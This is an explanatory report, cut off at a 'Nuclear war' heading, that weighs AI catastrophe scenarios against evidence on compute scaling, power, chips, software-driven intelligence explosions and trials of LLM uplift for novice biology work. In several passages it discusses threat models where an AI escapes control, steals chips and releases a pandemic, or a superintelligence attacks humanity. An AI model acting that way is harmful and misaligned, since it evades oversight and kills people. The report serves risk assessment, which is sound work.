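In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Epoch AI considered four possible limits on this growth and estimated the largest run each would allow. The table measures chips in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and data in tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

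| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that developers would run short of power first and chips second.

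Training compute has grown as forecast so far. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 took 28 months earlier, which almost exactly matches fourfold annual growth. Companies may have trained larger models since without publishing the figures. Another 400-fold increase would take until late 2029 at the same pace, or until spring 2029 at fivefold annual growth, Epoch AI's newer estimate of the trend.

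Power needs grow more slowly than the size of training runs. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts (MW) with their supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. On those assumptions, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

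The biggest sites have already reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, second, at 946 MW. These figures exclude cooling, which adds roughly 20 to 40 per cent to a site's consumption. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 per cent of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The order also depends on whether sites are ranked by electrical power or computing power. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July, against about 820,000 for New Carlisle in June, which may be why another Epoch AI report in November still called Colossus 2 the world's largest.

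The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it kept doubling from New Carlisle's present size, it would reach 5 GW in autumn 2028. But under current plans, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would give about 3.6 GW. Companies could still start a larger site, since the biggest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years.

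Connecting such sites to the grid may take longer than building them. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that American transmission lines took about ten years to complete, new power plants waited five years for a connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) also named grid delays and shortages of power equipment as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects companies not to build all of them.

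The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for three-quarters of the increase. That is an average of 44 GW of extra power for AI worldwide. A 6 GW training run looks attainable by 2030, but one at the top of Epoch AI's range would need 45 GW, so a single company would have to use about as much power as the whole projected increase for AI. However, the IEA's projection assumes current government policies, and a government determined to build power stations could exceed it.

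Chip supply is also broadly on schedule. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would have to make about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted sales equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At the past year's rate of growth, the total would pass 100 million about two years after that count.

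High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into a working chip, remain in short supply. Epoch AI identified them as the bottlenecks in 2024, and its *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that they had limited production in 2025, while the processors themselves had not. The IEA also lists both among the shortages.

Data is harder to check because developers rarely describe their training sets in full. In 2024 the largest known set had 15 trillion tokens, and the searchable web held about 500 trillion, more than 30 times as many. Developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its data by the same factor, and the compute needed grows with the product of the two. Thirty times the data would therefore support a run with 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 160 times the compute used to train Grok 4.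 At present growth rates, the largest runs would exhaust web text in late 2028 or early 2029, shortly before reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To continue, developers would need images and video, or text that AI models generate, which the 2024 estimates left out.

The delay in exchanging results between chips limits the size of a training run, and adding more chips would not remove it. A model processes its training data in batches, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order, with the chips exchanging results at every layer. Suppose each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch and the model has 850 layers. A batch then takes a tenth of a second, so nine months of training allows about 230 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Exchanging results takes longer when the chips are in different servers. At 400 microseconds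 per layer, the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 35 times the size of the run forecast for 2030.

*Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) places the first difficulties much lower. It estimates that moving data between chips would start to limit training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that communication delays would prevent runs above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run was 40 times smaller than the lower figure, so neither estimate has been tested. On the present trend, runs would reach the lower figure around the end of 2027.

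### How fast compute is growing

Several measures of AI hardware are growing at different speeds.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips, past year | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, past year | 4.6× | 5½ months |
| Power of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
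| Computing power of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025–2030 (IEA projection) | 1.16× | nearly 5 years |

The nine-month figure for new chips comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

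An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the number of agents the world's chips can run has grown much faster than the chips' raw speed. Running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips are much better at the first two.

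Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and total compute grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of all compute doubles annually. Starting from 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, the largest run would need all of them in just over four years. Epoch AI argues that scaling can continue only if the whole buildout accelerates, and that this would require "dramatic economic changes" because spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Weak demand is not the obstacle, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that the use of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

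If new chip output doubles every nine months, it will take seven and a half years to grow a thousandfold. In the two years of Joshua Clymer's story, it would grow about sixfold. In any story where AI ability increases far more than that within two years, most of the increase therefore has to come from better software. Binder's model leaves open whether an automated economy could build chip factories faster.

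### How many workers one data centre could replace

Karnofsky's scenario depends on the number of AI copies that can run at once, and measured power figures allow a rough estimate. Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and a server with eight modern chips uses about 12 kilowatts:

946,000 kW ÷ 12 kW ≈ 79,000 servers

Binder assumes that one such server, together with its share of the building, can replace 130 workers:

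79,000 × 130 ≈ 10 million workers

That is about 95 watts for each worker replaced, roughly what a resting human body uses. A server runs 168 hours a week, so 31 human-speed minds running nonstop could do the work of 130 people working 40 hours each. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing power leads to nearly the same answer. It puts the site at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each mind, a common central estimate for the human brain, Colossus 2 could run 2.2 million minds, enough to replace about 9 million workers. The agreement confirms the hardware arithmetic but provides no independent evidence about the brain.

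The brain figure is by far the weakest input. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reviewed several ways to estimate it and found values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. The result changes in proportion:

| Operations per second to match a brain | Workers that Colossus 2 could replace |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million |
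| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 |

The same range applies to the catastrophe stories. If Sable's 2,000 stolen chips were of this type, they could replace about 32,500 workers, though the plausible range is about 325 to more than 3 million. The company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies at fifty times human speed, equivalent to 15 million human-speed minds. It would need six sites the size of Colossus 2 at the central estimate, more than 600 at the highest, and a small part of one at the lowest. Six such sites would need slightly less power than the 6 GW that Epoch AI forecasts for a training run in 2030, so this step is demanding but not absurd for 2027.

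*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) avoids the brain comparison by starting from how many agents a chip can run. It uses memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers will produce from 2025 to 2027. Running the most capable models nonstop, these chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, they could match 8 billion full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These figures count only hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Delays in building data centres could also delay the use of some of the chips.

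Better software can increase the number of AI agents that run on the same chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, but better software explains much of it.

### Could software improve fast enough without more chips?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and making more chips. An intelligence explosion based on software alone would be the hardest to stop because it would not require new factories or power stations.

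Critics reply that the AI researchers would still have to wait for compute to run their experiments, as they do in *AI 2027*. The AI researchers would also run on chips, so a company would have to divide its hardware between them and their experiments.

The outcome depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, a company will use about σ per cent less compute per researcher. When σ is 0, the company cannot change the mix, like a taxi firm that needs one driver for each car on the road. When σ is high, the company can easily replace one with the other.

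A standard formula turns σ into a rate of progress:

R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the pace of research, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, with all three starting at 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the pace levels off whenever σ is below 1, at a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. (At exactly 1, where the formula for ρ breaks down, the pace rises with the square root of L.)

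| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 8× | 16× |
| 0.9 | 17× | 512× |
| 1 | 32× | no ceiling |
| 2.6 | 330× | no ceiling |

The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change the numbers, but σ matters far more. If σ is 0.5, unlimited researchers could only double the pace of progress, so a software explosion would end almost as soon as it started. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling on that pace is hundreds of times higher. The fiftyfold speedup in *AI 2027* requires a σ of at least 0.85, even with unlimited labour.

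Tom Davidson argues that a software explosion is possible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that low estimates of σ apply to AI research, because they usually come from studies of how firms in ordinary industries replace workers with machines. Better researchers can choose more useful experiments and learn more from each. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also train more models of a given ability, which allows more experiments without new hardware.

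That last argument works only if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as the best models grow, and more efficient algorithms do not let them run large numbers of experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic calculation gave a σ of about 2.6, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the best models, σ was close to zero.

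With a thousand times as much research labour, the first result would imply progress hundreds of times faster and the second almost no speedup. The data do not settle the dispute, but they show that it depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are also limited, covering only four companies over a decade. None of these companies has had a thousandfold increase in research labour while its compute stayed fixed, so applying even a precise estimate to that case would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

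Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

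World compute grew no faster in 2026 than in earlier years, so extra hardware across the industry cannot explain the change, but better algorithms or data might. AI systems may have helped find them, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. But OpenAI could also have devoted more of its own compute to pretraining. The test is also narrow because it uses only one company's code.

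METR's result therefore makes rapid software progress more credible, but it doesn't show that such progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because OpenAI's supply of compute was growing throughout. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending rose about threefold a year. A proper test would compare research teams with the same chips but very different amounts of AI labour.

### How far away the physical limits are

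Physics places a bound on computing efficiency, but today's chips are nowhere near it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Davidson and colleagues assume that each operation erases ten bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases 8, and they allow slightly more for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

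Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement. An H100 performs only about 3 × 10¹², so its room for improvement is closer to ten millionfold. But both figures assume ten bit erasures per operation, which is optimistic because ordinary multiplying circuits erase many more. Conventional chip designs could probably improve only about 200-fold. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.28 a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take more than 20 years.

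Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy that any computer must use to erase information. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, although nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Davidson and colleagues combine this with rough estimates for software and energy.

| Source of improvement | Room left |
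|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³-fold, with a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ |
| More efficient chips | about 200-fold with present designs, a few millionfold near Landauer's bound |
| More chips, using energy available on Earth | 300,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further billionfold |

The software figure is the least secure. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues compare this with a future model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one in a brain, as they suppose, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than the model. They multiply this by between 10⁴ and 10¹² because human brains get limited training and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible algorithm.

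But if a model could match human learning with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first factor would be 500 instead of 100,000, and the middle estimate would fall from 10¹³ to about 10¹¹. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning is also subject to the uncertainty in Carlsmith's brain estimate, since it equals about 30 years of a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 changes the room left in software by the same factor. Even the lowest of these figures would leave room for a very large improvement, but none of them measures how quickly researchers could achieve it.

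The estimate for energy on Earth multiplies two factors. AI's share of the world's electricity, which Davidson and colleagues put at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Some of the hundredfold rise has already happened. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that AI uses tens of gigawatts, and even 20 GW is about 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity.

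The second factor runs into the heat limit. Three thousand times present energy use is 60,000 terawatts. According to Balbi and Lingam's formula, generating that much power would warm the Earth by about 10°C, even with perfectly efficient black solar panels replacing ground that reflects 30 per cent of sunlight.

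## Biological weapons: evidence from past programmes and controlled trials

Causing a pandemic takes hardly any of the steel, gears or electricity that would limit a robot army, so most of the limits on factories don't apply to the engineered disease in the Sable story or the biological attack in *AI 2027*. Laboratory work might still be a bottleneck, because it takes skilled people, good organisation and time. AI could now supply the information that past attackers needed, but a knowledgeable chatbot might not help much if they lacked something else.

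### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, including some trained scientists, and its wealth is usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, but only a small group worked on the biological programme. The sect tried for several years but is not known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people.

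The Soviet Union had far greater resources. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about two decades after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes one of its delays in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent it, with extensive written instructions, to a plant in Kazakhstan, which needed five years to produce it. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the instructions to the new site took another three years. The result still differed from the original.

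Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is learned by practice and hard to write down. A protocol contains only what its writers could put into words, and scientists may do something essential without noticing. A team also knows things that no single member knows, so some of its knowledge is lost when it breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concluded from the American and Soviet programmes that gathering information and expertise does not guarantee success. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on archives and interviews with former weapons scientists. It describes programmes that were slow and expensive and rarely met expectations, however much their sponsors spent.

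Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Covert programmes usually start with little relevant expertise, and organising to avoid detection makes it harder for their staff to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that the mere threat of an inspection or police visit can make a programme pause work and move its equipment.

She applies the argument to AI. A user with no background in the subject cannot tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, and even perfect advice does not give anyone laboratory skill. She also criticises most assessments of AI for looking only at the design of a harmful organism. Turning an organism into a weapon takes further stages, and each needs different skills.

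### How much the record can rule out

Tacit knowledge is a bottleneck rather than a hard limit, in the terms used for factories. The plant in Kazakhstan eventually produced its weapon, so the case suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge causes a delay of years, at least for a human organisation of that kind.

There are also very few cases. Suppose ten groups had tried to make a biological weapon and all had failed. If each had a 26 per cent chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. Ten failures would therefore not rule out a success rate of one in four by the usual statistical standard.

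The known cases are not a random sample. They became public because somebody defected, the police made arrests or a government opened its archives. The record may omit states that built a weapon and never used it, which would make building one look harder than it is. It may also omit groups that gave up after a few months, which would make it look easier. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

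Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an American commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely with a biological weapon, would happen by 2013. No biological attack on the scale it feared took place. Adalja had given lectures based on the same reasoning, that the threat must be growing because laboratory methods had become simpler and organisms were widely available. The missed forecast suggests that this reasoning left something out, though one miss cannot show that the risk was small.

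Revill and Jefferson argue that new technology, especially information and communications technology, has partly eroded the barrier since then. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people have made similar claims about every new tool since the 1980s. She has a point about the earlier tools, but premature warnings about DNA synthesis and gene editing are weak evidence about AI, which can respond to a user's questions as the work goes along. Researchers still need to measure whether that makes a difference.

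In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to the concept of tacit knowledge because it lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People learn basic bench work in weeks or months, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic skills are not rare. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier. They and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree mainly about which kind of skill a dangerous outcome would depend on, and nobody can safely run an experiment to find out.

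### Trials of written plans

Researchers can safely test the narrower question of how much AI improves a person's performance, an improvement they call uplift. They usually give one group an AI system and the internet, and another group the internet alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the most accessible alternative. A plan that looks alarming may contain only information that its author could have found with a search engine.

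RAND ran an early trial of this kind on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and the results appeared in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND's summary, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), describes how teams of experts posed as malicious groups and planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and some with an LLM as well. It reports that the LLMs of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

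The study may have been too small for any effect of the AI to be measurable. It had 15 teams of three. By AI CERTs' account, RAND divided them among four scenarios and three conditions (the internet alone, or with one of two LLMs). That makes 12 combinations, with little more than one team for each, so one unusually able team could affect the result more than the AI did. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating such findings as conclusive. The study also tested only planning, by people who were already experts, with models that are now about three years old, so it is useful mainly as a record of the early evidence.

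Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Each group in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. The trial used a version of Claude without safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of those participants had to make anything work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to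 attempt five tasks modelled on work with viruses. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Almost nobody did.

| Completed all three core tasks | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
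| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The observed figures are 4 out of 77 people and 5 out of 76. Headline writers could fairly have reported that LLMs made no significant difference, but that doesn't mean LLMs had no effect.

The ratio of 0.79 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which shows how far chance could have moved the result. Over many repeated trials, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. A ratio of 1 would mean that LLMs made no difference, and because the interval contains 1, the result is not statistically significant. The interval also contains 0.5 and 2, so the data are compatible with LLMs halving a novice's chance of finishing or doubling it. If four more people in the LLM group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.58.

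Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about one time in four. The power was low because few people in either group succeeded, many fewer than the planners had expected.

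Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. LLM users also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this calculation in advance, and it depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are, so it is less reliable than the main result would have been if more participants had succeeded.

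The researchers conclude that the average benefit was probably less than 2.6-fold, but this is an average over ordinary student volunteers. A catastrophe would need only one success among everyone who tried, and the most able or persistent attacker may be nothing like the average volunteer.

The setting was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. However, they were not allowed to study at home or ask another person for help. Most importantly, the tasks stopped far short of a weapon, so completing them all would not show that someone could run a weapons project. Failing them in eight weeks also does not show that a person would fail in two years.

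Many people took the result as support for the tacit knowledge argument. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND and found that this explanation was incomplete. The models had often given wrong advice, so some participants went wrong before their manual skill mattered. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could reply that she predicted such failures, since the novices didn't spot the errors. But if wrong advice contributed to the failures, better models might reduce them without making users more skilled. The reanalysis involved no new laboratory work, so it can't show how much more novices would achieve now.

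In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as the laboratory trial, Zhang (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve by computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the bottom of that interval is above the laboratory trial's estimate of the average benefit. One ratio measures accuracy on problems and the other measures completion of physical tasks, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of laboratory success. LLMs working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help that the models could give.

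### Newer models

Most of the later evidence comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic (2026) described a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked the protocols for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

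The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 probably wasn't better than Opus 4.6, since the groups were small and the earlier one had an extra day. Differences of this size between models may mean little. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the internet group averaged 0.27 and the model working alone averaged 0.68, according to notes on the system card titled *Section 2*.

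This is fairly good evidence of uplift in writing protocols, even for trained biologists. But no participant produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

Tests of later models tell us less about uplift because they often lack a comparison group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. In a defensive exercise about a crop disease, general biologists using the model did almost as well as specialists using it, and graders could not reliably tell their work apart. This suggests the model can make up for much of a gap in specialist knowledge. But the system card describes no group that worked without the model, so the evidence for the size of the benefit is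 opinion. For example, seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without it. Reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about unskilled users still seems to apply.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from the November system card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its next danger threshold for biology, but doubted that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. That doubt seems justified, because the days of work saved are graders' guesses,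 and a steady rise in those guesses doesn't show where real danger begins.

System cards usually describe what a model can do without its safeguards, which is more than most users can get from it. For example, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the version for general use, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology. Results from tests without safeguards are therefore more relevant to the risk from a stolen model, or from an AI system acting on its own, than to the risk from an ordinary subscriber.

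Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among its users in September. The users in all five cases were scientists. The cases do not prove that anyone meant harm, but they suggest that a skilled person who saves a few weeks could be a bigger concern than a beginner who learns to use the equipment.

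Any laboratory trial will also be hard to complete and publish before newer models appear. Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

### Weapons made in bulk and diseases that spread

Some biological weapons harm only people who come into direct contact with the material an attacker releases. Anthrax, for instance, hardly ever spreads between people. To harm more people, an attacker has to make more of the weapon and deliver it more widely, so production and logistics limit the damage much as they limit the number of tanks or shells an army can use.

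A contagious pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects, so its final reach depends much less on how much of it anyone made than on how easily it spreads, how many people are immune and how everyone else responds. While an outbreak is growing steadily, starting with a tenth as many cases delays it by only 3.3 doubling times. An estimate of manufacturing capacity is therefore very little help in judging a pandemic scenario, though it is very useful for judging one that requires a million robots a month.

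Production limits may matter more to defenders than to attackers. Vaccines, tests and protective masks have to be manufactured, unlike a pathogen that spreads by itself, and a country facing a fast pandemic would need huge numbers of them at once. A shortage of factories could therefore make such a scenario worse instead of slowing it down.

Someone still has to create a disease that behaves as intended, so the obstacles of skill and organisation remain. In the Sable story, the AI causes its pandemic within months of escaping, while it still has few resources of its own. That schedule looks very fast compared with the Soviet experience, but five years in a secretive state bureaucracy is not a minimum, just as the fifteen years spent on the F-35 is not. The attack in *AI 2027* comes in mid-2030, after a superintelligent AI has had more than two years to work and controls a robot economy. Results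 from students using 2025 chatbots are a poor guide to what such a system could do. Whether even a successful pandemic could kill everyone depends more on how and where people live than on how the disease was made.

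## Scenario analysis: could nuclear war, disease or climate change kill everyone

People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and a few are always aboard submarines or at polar research stations. A disaster could kill nearly everyone and bring down every government without ending the species. In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI system could kill everyone. They assumed the system would try to, and set aside its motive, which takes up much of the wider debate.

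In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how a team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. Neither the collapse of society nor the death of 99 per cent of humanity would count as a refutation.

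The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to test, because failing to find a conclusive scenario might mean that none exists, or only that the team of three missed one. The team dismissed nuclear war, could not decide about disease, and found a possible counterexample in climate change.

### Nuclear war

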